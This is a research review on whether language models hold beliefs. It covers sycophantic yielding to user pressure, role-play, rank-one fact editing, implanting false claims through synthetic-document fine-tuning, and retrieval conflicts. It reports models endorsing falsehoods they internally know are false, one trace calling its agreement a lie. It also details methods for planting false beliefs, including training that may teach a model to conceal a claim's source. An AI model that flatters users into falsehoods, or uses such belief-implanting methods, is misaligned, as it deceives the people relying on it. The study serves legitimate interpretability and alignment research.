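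The test is a severe one. A claim counted as abandoned at a given turn if the model gave way in any one of five runs. If a model gave way in 10% of independent runs, the chance of at least one lapse in five would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The results therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether a conversation ended when the model gave in or continued to the twentieth turn, so it is hard to tell how often models returned to the truth.

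Suspending judgement also counted as giving way, and the results don't separate it from asserting the falsehood, although the two are very different. A philosophy student who can't answer a sceptical argument may suspend judgement about the shape of the Earth during a seminar and still rely on the Earth being round when booking a flight.

Sokol and colleagues showed that none of the eight older models protected these central claims reliably, and that the newer ones still had weak points. They didn't test humans, so the study can't show that people would do better under the same pressure. It also had no comparison group of minor claims, so it can't show whether the models protect central claims somewhat better than minor ones.

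### When giving way is reasonable

A user's objection can be evidence even when the user gives no reason for it. Suppose users object to 10% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the model's credence in its answer is p, an objection should change it to

P(correct | objection) = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.3(1 − p))

If a user's objection lowers the model's credence in its answer from 0.95 to about 0.86, the model should keep the answer. The same objection would lower a credence of 0.6 to about 0.33, in which case the model should look for a better answer. Repeating the objection should have much less effect, because a stubborn user would repeat it whether or not the answer was right.

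*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy against Bayesian updating. It found that sycophancy increased the errors of models that already updated too much. In models that updated too little, sycophancy usually brought their probabilities closer to the right value, but only by accident.

Even a bare objection can improve a model's answers, as Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found with four small open models. Lee asked multiple-choice questions, objected to every answer without giving a reason, and let the model reply before reading its final choice. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

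Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Objections therefore help when a is below c/(c + k). On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B started with 66.0% accuracy. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones:

Δ = 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 ≈ 0.057

Accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points when the model could write a longer reply. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. The longer reply let the model work through the question again, so much of the benefit probably came from the extra reasoning that the objection prompted.

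Some of the changes were unreasonable. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 0.9. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. A concession is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its answer, and even weaker evidence that it has changed a belief.

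Training models to resist pressure may make them worse at accepting corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes yielding to a user who provides no new information from correcting a mistake in response to relevant evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found the two behaviors linked even when the model should clearly reject a false claim or accept a reliable correction. Lee found a similar link when steering Qwen3-4B without letting it reason. The intervention cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

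The newest models seem to have more trouble resisting pressure than accepting good evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, and none ever broke the rule that it should update when the user supplied facts that justified a change of position. The same models broke the rule against yielding to mere pressure in an average of 33% of the sycophancy conversations.

### Accommodation

A model that yields without good evidence may have lost a belief, or it may be accommodating the user while still representing the correct answer. One way to tell is to read the model's written reasoning, or trace. Tang and colleagues checked whether the correct position still appeared in the trace at the turn where the model endorsed a false claim. It did in 83% of the collapses they examined for each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the conversation about traffic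 lights, DeepSeek's trace described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out.

Loss of belief explains that reply poorly. The percentages are weaker evidence, because a trace can mention the correct position without endorsing it, and a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. The analysis also leaves out some collapses by Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they didn't write a trace at every turn.

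When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The instruction contained no information about the topics of the conversations, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to resist. The instruction also made many of the models respond less warmly. In conversations designed to test whether models respond properly to the user's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, which suggests that agreeing with users had partly been a way of supporting them.

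### Playing a role

Accommodation requires someone to please, but a model's answers can change even when there is no one to please. In the scripted argument, Gemma's representations changed to match whichever speaker it was playing. On the role-play account, the conversation cues a character and the model produces what that character would say. An agreeable assistant is also a character, so accommodation may often be a special case of role-play.

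In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how much playing a role changes what a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, including Darwin, and probed its response to claims that people of the period believed but that are now known to be false, such as that an invisible aether carries light. When only a prompt assigned the role, the model identified itself as the character every time, but its internal representation of what is true changed little.

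Training the model on 300 answers in character also had little effect on these marks. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, it raised the score of the period beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time when challenged. Training the character's outlook into the model more thoroughly raised the score by 0.124 and the defence rate to 62.3%. A model can therefore play a part convincingly with little change in what it marks as true, but deeper training begins to change those marks.

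These results seem to conflict with the inversions in Gemma. This may be because Gemma's context contained several turns in which it had apparently already made the character's claims, while Llama's prompt only described a character. The two studies also used different models and probes. Running both procedures on one model would show whether the amount of earlier conversation explains the difference.

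### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations make different predictions about what should happen after a model changes its answer:

| Explanation | Does stronger evidence have more effect? | Does the model still represent the old answer as correct? | Does the old answer return when the pressure or role ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of belief | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Warranted updating | Yes | No | Only with new evidence |
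| Accommodation | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Playing a role | Only if it suits the role | Possibly | Yes |

Checking whether the old answer returns in a new conversation is too easy a test, because the new context is empty. A better test would continue the same conversation but remove the reason to agree or stay in character. Suppose a user has talked a model into saying that Kazakhstan's capital is still called Nur-Sultan. Someone could then ask it, in the same conversation, to address a letter to a ministry in the capital and make sure the letter arrives. If it writes "Astana", it was probably accommodating the user. If it writes "Nur-Sultan", it may have changed its view, or it may still be playing along.

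Evidence on this is limited. When Gemma criticised its earlier claims in a new exchange at the end of the chakra conversation, its representations moved partly back towards the facts, as the role-play explanation predicts. Geng and colleagues observed changes in tool choices, which are harder to explain as politeness because the model was completing a task. But these choices mostly concerned moral and political questions, where a real change of position would be less surprising.

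Sokol and colleagues propose using probes to test whether a model still marks the old answer as correct at the moment it changes its answer. Researchers can do this with open models, but outsiders studying closed ones such as GPT-6 Astra have to rely on behaviour and whatever reasoning the developer discloses. On plain facts, that evidence currently suggests that the model is accommodating the user rather than losing its belief, because the correct answer often still appears in its reasoning and a short instruction prevents most failures.

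Role-play fits the changes in Gemma better, but it doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs. An actor who plays a flat-earther still has their own beliefs and acts on them outside the theatre. Gemma's steady answers on general science might similarly come from beliefs of its own, or the character it was playing might just have had ordinary views about physics. Philosophers also disagree about whether any such beliefs would belong to the model, the conversation or the character.

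## What happens when a stored fact is deliberately changed

Researchers can also change a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer in every later conversation. This is a good test for belief. Someone who comes to believe that Kazakhstan has moved its capital back to Almaty will expect to find the ministries there, look up different flights and treat recent maps as out of date, whereas someone who has only memorised a new phrase will repeat it and otherwise carry on as before. The extent of these other changes is therefore better evidence of belief than the edited answer itself.

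### Rewriting a single association

Meng and colleagues published the best-known method for rewriting one fact in 2022. They first looked for the place where a model recalls the fact, using a procedure called causal tracing. For the prompt "The capital of Kazakhstan is", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally, saving all its activations and the probability of "Astana".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "Kazakhstan". The model loses track of which country the prompt is about, and "Astana" becomes much less likely.
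3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.
4. Do the same for every other token and layer, and compare how much each restored activation helps.

The effect of an activation is the probability it brings back:

effect = P(Astana | noise, activation restored) − P(Astana | noise)

If the noise cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and one restored activation raises it to 0.5, the effect is 0.4. Restoring activations in the last layers had a large effect, as expected, since the model has nearly finished computing the answer there. The more interesting effect was in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and it came mostly from the feed-forward blocks. Meng and colleagues took these blocks to be where the model stores the fact.

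Their editing method treats such a block as a key-value memory. Its output is kV, where V holds the values and k is the whole list of their activations, which Meng and colleagues call the key. They find the key k₀ that the subject produces, averaged over several texts, and then search for an output v₀ that would make the model give the new answer. The last step is to solve for a small change to V that turns k₀ into v₀. Leaving out one correction, the new matrix is

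V′ = V + k₀ᵀ(v₀ − k₀V) / (k₀ · k₀)

Multiplying k₀ by V′ gives exactly v₀, so the model now retrieves the new value for the subject. The method is called rank-one editing because the added matrix is the product of a single column and a single row. The correction omitted here uses a sample of ordinary text to protect the most common keys.

For any other key k, the same formula gives

kV′ = kV + [(k · k₀) / (k₀ · k₀)] × (v₀ − k₀V)

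How much of the change an input receives therefore depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited one. If k₀ is (1, 0), an input with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change and one with the key (0, 1) receives none. A new wording of the question about Kazakhstan may well have a similar key. But "Almaty is the capital of" starts with a different subject, and its key may hardly overlap. The overlap depends on how similar the activations are, not on what follows from the new fact.

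Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing, a method meant to locate where a model stores a fact, was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change that fact. This is consistent with the tracing results, because tracing measures which activations can repair a damaged computation, while an edit only has to shift the output enough to produce a new answer. A network adds up contributions from many layers, so changing any one of several layers can be enough.

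### Whether an edit reaches its consequences

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues used the term "ripple effects" for the other changes that an edit should cause. They found that models edited with the leading methods often failed to make these changes consistently. This failure is hard to measure exactly because most consequences of a real fact are only probable, and people disagree about how probable they are.

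Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, got round this by inventing a world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took people, places and properties from the database Wikidata and made some properties depend on others. For example, a person's place of study made some occupations more likely. They trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, on 204 million tokens of text about this world, and it memorised over 90% of its 100,000 facts.

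They then edited the model with a rank-one form of fine-tuning, which earlier work had found competitive with Meng and colleagues' method. The standard of comparison was a Bayesian reasoner that had counted the same sentences and then received the new fact as strong evidence. It worked out a person's likely occupation from the schools they might have attended:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person), summed over schools

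Suppose that after an edit, the reasoner is 95% sure that someone attended a school where 60% of students become politicians, and 5% sure that they attended a school where 2% do. The probability that this person is a politician is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57.

In one case, the edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new university, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model produced the new university but not the new occupation. It didn't even classify the new sentence about her education as true.

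The table shows how often the model's answer matched the reasoner's, for edits that should have changed a related answer:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same property of another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The related property of another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edit was precise, since facts about other subjects hardly changed, but it was also isolated. One would expect both results from changing a phrase.

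The 1% comes from a tiny model that never learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean, so its probabilities were incoherent before anyone edited it. The figure is not an estimate for current systems, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. But the experiment shows that a model can learn a new answer perfectly without learning anything that follows from it.

### Training on documents that take a claim for granted

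Another way to change a fact is to train the model on text from a world where the new claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a several-paragraph description of such a world. A language model then wrote thousands of documents set in it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revised them for clarity and consistency with the description. With the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, some documents might state the temperature and others just assume it.

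The researchers fine-tuned a model on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions, which a person who believes a fact about cakes doesn't usually do.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions the language model writing them received. More varied documents greatly improved the trained model's use of the claim in other tasks, but made little difference when it was asked about the claim directly. Paraphrases were enough to teach a model to state a claim, but teaching it to rely on the claim required text that applied the claim in many settings.

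### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues used "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like a fact learned in pre-training. They measured how broadly the model applies the claim, how well the claim holds up when challenged, and how closely its representation inside the model resembles that of genuine knowledge.

They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared document training with two alternatives. The first was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions and kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent method related to Meng and colleagues'.

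Tests of generality used tasks in which the claim mattered but the question didn't mention it. A model that had learned the false baking temperature might have to program a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Models with a system prompt and models trained on documents both used most of the false claims in such tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to. Although the training documents were all in English, the models trained on them also gave answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean that matched the false claims.

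The robustness tests compared models given a false claim in a system prompt with models trained on documents that supported it. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models with only a system prompt often gave the claim up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. Some of the trained models tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

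More reasoning didn't help models reject the implanted claims either. The team trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, on six of the claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between accepting and rejecting the claim in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question what they firmly hold, and that later training might change this.

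To test whether implanted claims resembled genuine knowledge, the researchers used truth probes trained on ordinary statements. After a system prompt or document training, these probes usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. A stricter test, in a smaller Llama model, used 20 implanted false claims, 20 implanted true ones and 20 facts that had not been implanted. The researchers trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. This probe had a good chance of finding any single direction in the activations that distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths.

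Results after document training depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

| Type of false claim | Example | Under scrutiny | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed every one |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed three of five |
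| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often given up | Detected |

The stricter probe may have detected the style of the training text rather than disbelief in the model. The probe was partly sensitive to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

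The results for recent events are weaker evidence than they look. The untrained model often favored the false version already, because the real events were surprising and the false claims denied that they had happened. The scores also exclude answers that were ambiguous or took no position, so they don't show how often a model gave such answers.

### Why the other methods stayed shallow

A system prompt does not change the knowledge in the weights, so the model can fall back on that knowledge when told to think critically. The ordinary truth probes did not detect this. They classified most prompted claims as true, and the model's fragility became clear only when the researchers put it under pressure. As with the changes in Gemma during a conversation, a probe's reading at one moment poorly predicted what the model would do once the context changed.

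Slocum and colleagues also openly told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on documents did better when given the same instruction to scrutinise their reasoning, which suggests that they weren't just pretending in this way.

AlphaEdit had a different problem, which was that it links one subject to one new object, so the team had to break each invented world into single sentences. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and the model couldn't connect it with the rest of the story. Longer sentences distorted the key, because the activations at the subject's last token also carry information about the words before it. Making more edits for each claim didn't reliably help. The test was harder than the simple swaps such methods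 were designed for, but beliefs about the world are often as complicated as these claims.

### Claims that resisted

Even document training had trouble with blatant falsehoods. A model trained on the inverse cube law would use it to solve physics problems, but would identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Someone who believed the law wouldn't call it false, so it is hard to describe the model as either believing the law or not believing it.

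The lower the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, the weaker the implanted claim tended to be afterwards. On most measures, a simple curve based on that initial probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims (r² of nearly 0.6).

This looks like Quine's web of beliefs. If the facts in a model's weights support one another, a false law of gravity has to overcome everything the model has learned about orbits and tides. But the true law also appears far more often in the training text than the details of a golfer's career, so frequency alone might make it harder to replace, even if the model stored every fact separately. Comparing common but isolated facts with rare but well-connected ones would help separate the two explanations.

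The credibility of the documents also had surprisingly little effect on what the models learned. Replacing the fictional experts in them with famous ones, or removing all names and institutions, made no clear difference. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document labelling it as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the others, although the model easily recognised the notice when asked about it.

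A person who read such a notice would normally discount the document. So training on documents can produce a state that behaves much like a belief, through a process that responds only weakly to the quality of the evidence. Training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend was the only change that prevented belief in every type of claim. Without those instructions, the model went back to the true answers.

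### Effects on neighbouring claims

If a model connects an implanted claim to related claims, its representations of those claims should change too. Small probing experiments on two Llama 3 models had mixed results. The experiments used three blatant falsehoods, such as bad instructions for baking cakes, and a probe that rated the probability of other statements each falsehood should have made more likely. These ratings rose for all three falsehoods in the model with 3 billion weights, but clearly rose for only one in the model with 8 billion. In the larger model, training raised the rating of the false baking claim from 0.09 to 0.47, while the ratings of the related statements stayed at about 0.45.

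The smaller model's ratings for unrelated statements also shifted, so some of its apparent inferences may have been part of a general shift in ratings. Training on the falsehoods also made plain truths and plain falsehoods harder for the probe to separate, but training on maths problems had a similar effect, so false content may not be the only cause. The experiments used 20 statements of each kind per falsehood, which is too few to settle how far changes spread.

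### Making a claim in the prompt behave like knowledge

Document training changes the weights separately for each claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by a tag containing its claim, and then put new claims in the tag.

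The main measure was the share of answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, this share rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model often accepted a tagged claim too, but nearly always mentioned where the claim came from.

People often cite sources for things they firmly believe, so naming a source is not evidence of disbelief. But in robustness tests where a user objected twice and appealed to authoritative sources, the model was also less likely to maintain a claim from the tag than a model trained on documents about that one claim.

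Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false claim in the tag. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false claims as for true ones, so there was no sign that it internally represented its own statements as false. Further training with a reward for not mentioning the tag raised the main measure again, but the researchers warn that this may only have taught the model to hide the source.

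With the chosen training settings, the model asserted a false claim only while the tag was present. It had learned a general way of treating tagged text, and the claim itself stayed in the context. A dispositionalist could say that the model believes the claim for the length of a conversation, but the claim doesn't last from one conversation to the next, as Kai's belief about snails does.

### What would count as a correct revision

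All these tests assume that researchers know what a model should conclude after an edit, but often nobody knows. Suppose an edit makes Almaty the capital of Kazakhstan. The government may have moved back there, it may never have left, or the city now called Astana may have been renamed Almaty. Each possibility has different consequences for maps, flights and the history of 1997, when the capital moved from Almaty, and the edit doesn't specify which one is true.

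Hase and colleagues describe this as a problem of many possible worlds. It gets worse as claims become stranger, because nobody can list everything that would be different if the Moon were made of cheese. Slocum and colleagues reduce the problem by describing the invented world in detail. For a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, they could specify whether the length of a year changes. The drawback is that their tests measure both how well the model has learned a particular story and how well it draws its own conclusions.

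The conclusions a model should draw from an edit also depend on its other beliefs, just as two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different beliefs. An odd conclusion after an edit may therefore be a mistake, or it may follow from something else the model holds. Telling which requires knowing the model's other beliefs, but researchers make the edit partly to test whether it has any.

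Most edits also come without a source or supporting evidence. A sensible person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would ask who had said so, and might reject the claim. The tests of belief depth count acceptance as success, so a model that resists the inverse cube law scores badly even though resistance is the more rational response. The tests measure how much a state behaves like a belief once it is there, not whether the model had good reason to adopt it.

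There is also little reason to expect fine-tuning to trigger rational revision. Hase and colleagues point out that training to predict fixed text never requires a model to update an old view in the light of new information. They do cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which would be a step toward such revision, but the experiments with famous experts and warning notices found little sign of it.

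It may be unclear whose beliefs an edit is meant to change. On one view, a language model simulates the people who wrote its training text and has no beliefs of its own, so an edit might change what one simulated character believes but not what the others believe. On another, the model is more like a database, and its developers are responsible for any contradictions in it. Hase and colleagues think that training for truthful and consistent answers may give a model beliefs of its own, but nobody knows to what extent. When an edit fails to spread, the cause might be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its imitation of many writers.

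Document training doesn't remove this doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that beliefs implanted this way might still be role-play or depend on the context, and that checking for them is much the same problem as checking for any other belief. The models that had learned to pretend gave the false answers under one instruction and the true ones without it, so testing them only under that instruction would have made the pretence look like belief.

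## What a retrieval index holds, and how models use retrieved text

Changing a fact in a model's weights is laborious and may not change the conclusions that follow from that fact. Developers often leave the weights alone and use software to find relevant documents and put them in the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A model whose training text ends in early 2022 can then answer that Kazakhstan's capital is Astana, if the right document is in the context and the model relies on it.

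### From a question to a passage

A typical system works in seven steps, the first three of them before anyone asks a question:

1. Software splits each document into passages.
2. An embedding model, usually a neural network built from a language model, turns each passage into a vector called an embedding. Its training places texts with related content close together.
3. The software stores the vectors and the passages in the index.
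4. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too.
5. The software ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's.
6. It copies the top few passages into the context, next to the question.
7. The language model generates an answer from the combined text.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

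Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most retrieval models produce vectors of length 1, so their cosine is just their dot product.

Suppose an index holds a report from 2019 on the decree that named the capital Nur-Sultan and one from 2022 on the decree that restored the name Astana. With made-up embeddings of two numbers each, a question at (0.8, 0.6) gives the earlier report a score of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936 and the later one 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Rewording the question moves its vector to (1, 0) and reverses the order:

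| Question vector | 2019 report (0.96, 0.28) | 2022 report (0.6, 0.8) | Top passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.936 | 0.96 | 2022 |
| (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.6 | 2019 |

If the software copies only the top passage, one user's question brings "Astana" into the context and the other's brings "Nur-Sultan". The two-entry block in the weights was sensitive to wording in the same way. But the weights blend traces of many texts, while the index keeps each report whole and can also keep its date and publisher. The index holds both reports without marking either name as the true one.

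### What a similarity score leaves out

A high score means that a passage is about the same thing as the question, not that the passage is true. "Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan" and "Astana is not the capital of Kazakhstan" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may lie close together. An embedding model can learn to separate them, but both may still rank high, because a passage that denies a claim is as relevant to that claim as one that asserts it.

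The formula also has no term for a passage's date or reliability. A year mentioned in the passage may shift its embedding a little, but the word "now" in a question doesn't clearly match 2022 better than 2019. A sentence has the same embedding whether it appears in a constitution or an anonymous forum post.

Developers can make up for some of this by filtering passages by recorded date or favouring certain publishers, in which case they are the ones judging which sources deserve trust. They can also run the top passages through a cross-encoder, a slower network that processes the question and a passage together and so is more likely to detect a "not".

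### A limit on which documents can come back together

Even with perfect training, the number of dimensions in the vectors limits which sets of documents a search can return. If four documents have two-dimensional vectors pointing north, east, south and west, then wherever the question's vector points, the two closest documents are always neighbours, such as north and east. No search can return north and south as the top two. With a third dimension, the four vectors can be arranged so that a search can return any pair.

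Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this. They asked how many dimensions d an index of n documents needs if every possible set of k documents is to be the top result for some question. They also required a clear margin, with each document in the set scoring at least 2γ higher than each document outside it. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

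1. Take any two different sets. One contains a document A that the other lacks, and the other contains a document B that the first lacks. The question for one set must favour A over B by 2γ, and the question for the other must favour B over A by 2γ. This is possible only if the two question vectors are at least 2γ apart.
2. Spheres of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap.
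3. The question vectors have length 1, so all these spheres fit inside one sphere of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large sphere has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones.

There is one small sphere for each set. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k documents out of n, this gives

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

One hundred documents can form 4,950 different pairs. With γ = 0.1, d must be at least 8.51/2.40 ≈ 3.5, so the embeddings need at least four dimensions. For a million documents, the minimum is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search mostly have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

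The real requirement is much higher than this minimum. Weller and colleagues used an algorithm to optimize the vectors directly, without any text, so that every pair of documents could be retrieved. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives a minimum of four. Extending the curve from such small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions stop being enough at about 4 million documents and 4,096 at about 250 million. The extrapolation is long, but a real embedding model should do worse, since it has to work from the text and handle questions it wasn't fitted to.

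They also built a test called LIMIT from very simple sentences, such as "Jon likes apples", and questions such as "Who likes apples?". Together, the questions call for every combination of documents. Even state-of-the-art embedding models failed the test.

Most users never need every combination, and this limit does not affect a search for one capital city. It is more likely to affect compound requests, such as one for novels that either date from 1849 or are by George Sand. An index can therefore contain every document an answer needs, yet have no question vector that retrieves them all together. Networks also store facts they fail to recall, but a person can open and read the files in an index. The proof covers only searches with a single vector per text, so it does not apply to methods that give each document several vectors or use a cross-encoder.

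### Documents that disagree

The retrieved passages in a model's context may contradict one another. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) collected the top ten Google results for a range of questions and had people label the type of conflict among them. Some results were out of date, some expressed conflicting opinions, and some gave complementary information that only seemed contradictory. A good answer would use the newest text when others are out of date, report both sides of a dispute, and combine complementary details. Even carefully edited sources can conflict. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) cites two projects in which Wikipedia passages supported incompatible answers.

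Knowledge conflicts are rare in text that search engines retrieve, according to Augenstein, whose group studied real web pages used for checking claims. Artificial test sets exaggerate how much such conflicts matter and how often models reject the text they are given. Nearly all the experiments on how models choose between a document and their weights use artificial conflicts, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it.

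### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether models follow a document that contradicts their stored answer, meaning the answer they learned in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name of the same kind. One altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, instead of Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

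M = kept / (kept + switched)

where "kept" counts the original answers and "switched" the answers taken from the altered passage. The measure leaves out answers that match neither, which were common.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write fluent passages that supported wrong answers with invented details. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website. Models given only such passages nearly always adopted the wrong answer.

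Later work often summarizes each study with one number, saying that Longpre and colleagues' models kept the stored answer about 47% of the time and that Xie and colleagues' models followed the document about 96% of the time. Results in both studies varied by model and question type. The text of the 2021 paper gives a range of ratios. For a model trained on one popular question set, M was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in training and 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. For the largest models, M reached 50% or more on familiar questions. The 96% matches one result from 2023, in which ChatGPT was given two opposing passages about well-defined facts and kept its stored answer 3.7% of the time. The eight models in that test ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%, and one of them kept its answer 44.9% of the time on yes-or-no questions that required reasoning.

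Much of the remaining difference comes from the passages. Xie and colleagues also swapped names in passages, which produced sentences like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". The same models that accepted fluent passages often kept their stored answers when given these, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. A passage with a swapped name still contains many clues to the original.

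Longpre and colleagues also found that models ignored passages more often if the passages in their training had been less relevant. Adding altered passages to the training data, with the altered answer marked as correct, cut M from 27.1% to 1.9%. Developers can therefore largely control how far a model defers to documents, so it is risky to generalize from either study to all language models.

### Three situations

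In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that researchers have been comparing results from different situations. Whether a model follows a lone document depends mostly on how coherent the document is. If the document competes with the model's own answer, for example because the model has just given it, the outcome depends on how well the model has learned the fact. If the instructions name the source to use, they largely determine which source the model follows.

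This proposal puts the two headline figures in the same situation, that of a lone document, and explains the gap between them by coherence. Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence, so the support for that part comes from Xie and colleagues' comparison. The new experiments covered the other two parts, using 450 questions about such things as who directed a film. The "document" was a single sentence that named the wrong person. The table shows how often each model followed it, with the last column coming from a separate set of 100 questions:

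| Model | Lone document | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to answer only from the document, every model did so nearly every time. DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates its resistance, because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases.

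The models' own answers were also less reliable than the table suggests. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of their "stored" answers were wrong, and some were probably guesses. It is sensible to give up a guess when a document contradicts it. In a version where the prompt only reminded Llama of its earlier answer, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

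### How well the model knows the fact

Jeripity Venkata separates two properties of a stored fact. Strength is how often the fact appeared in training, estimated from Wikipedia page views. Uniqueness is whether the training text gave one consistent version of the fact, estimated from how rarely people edited the subject's entry in the database Wikidata. The two were unrelated in this sample, and only strength predicted whether a model kept its answer. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. Llama switched on 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini's rate was nearly the same for both groups.

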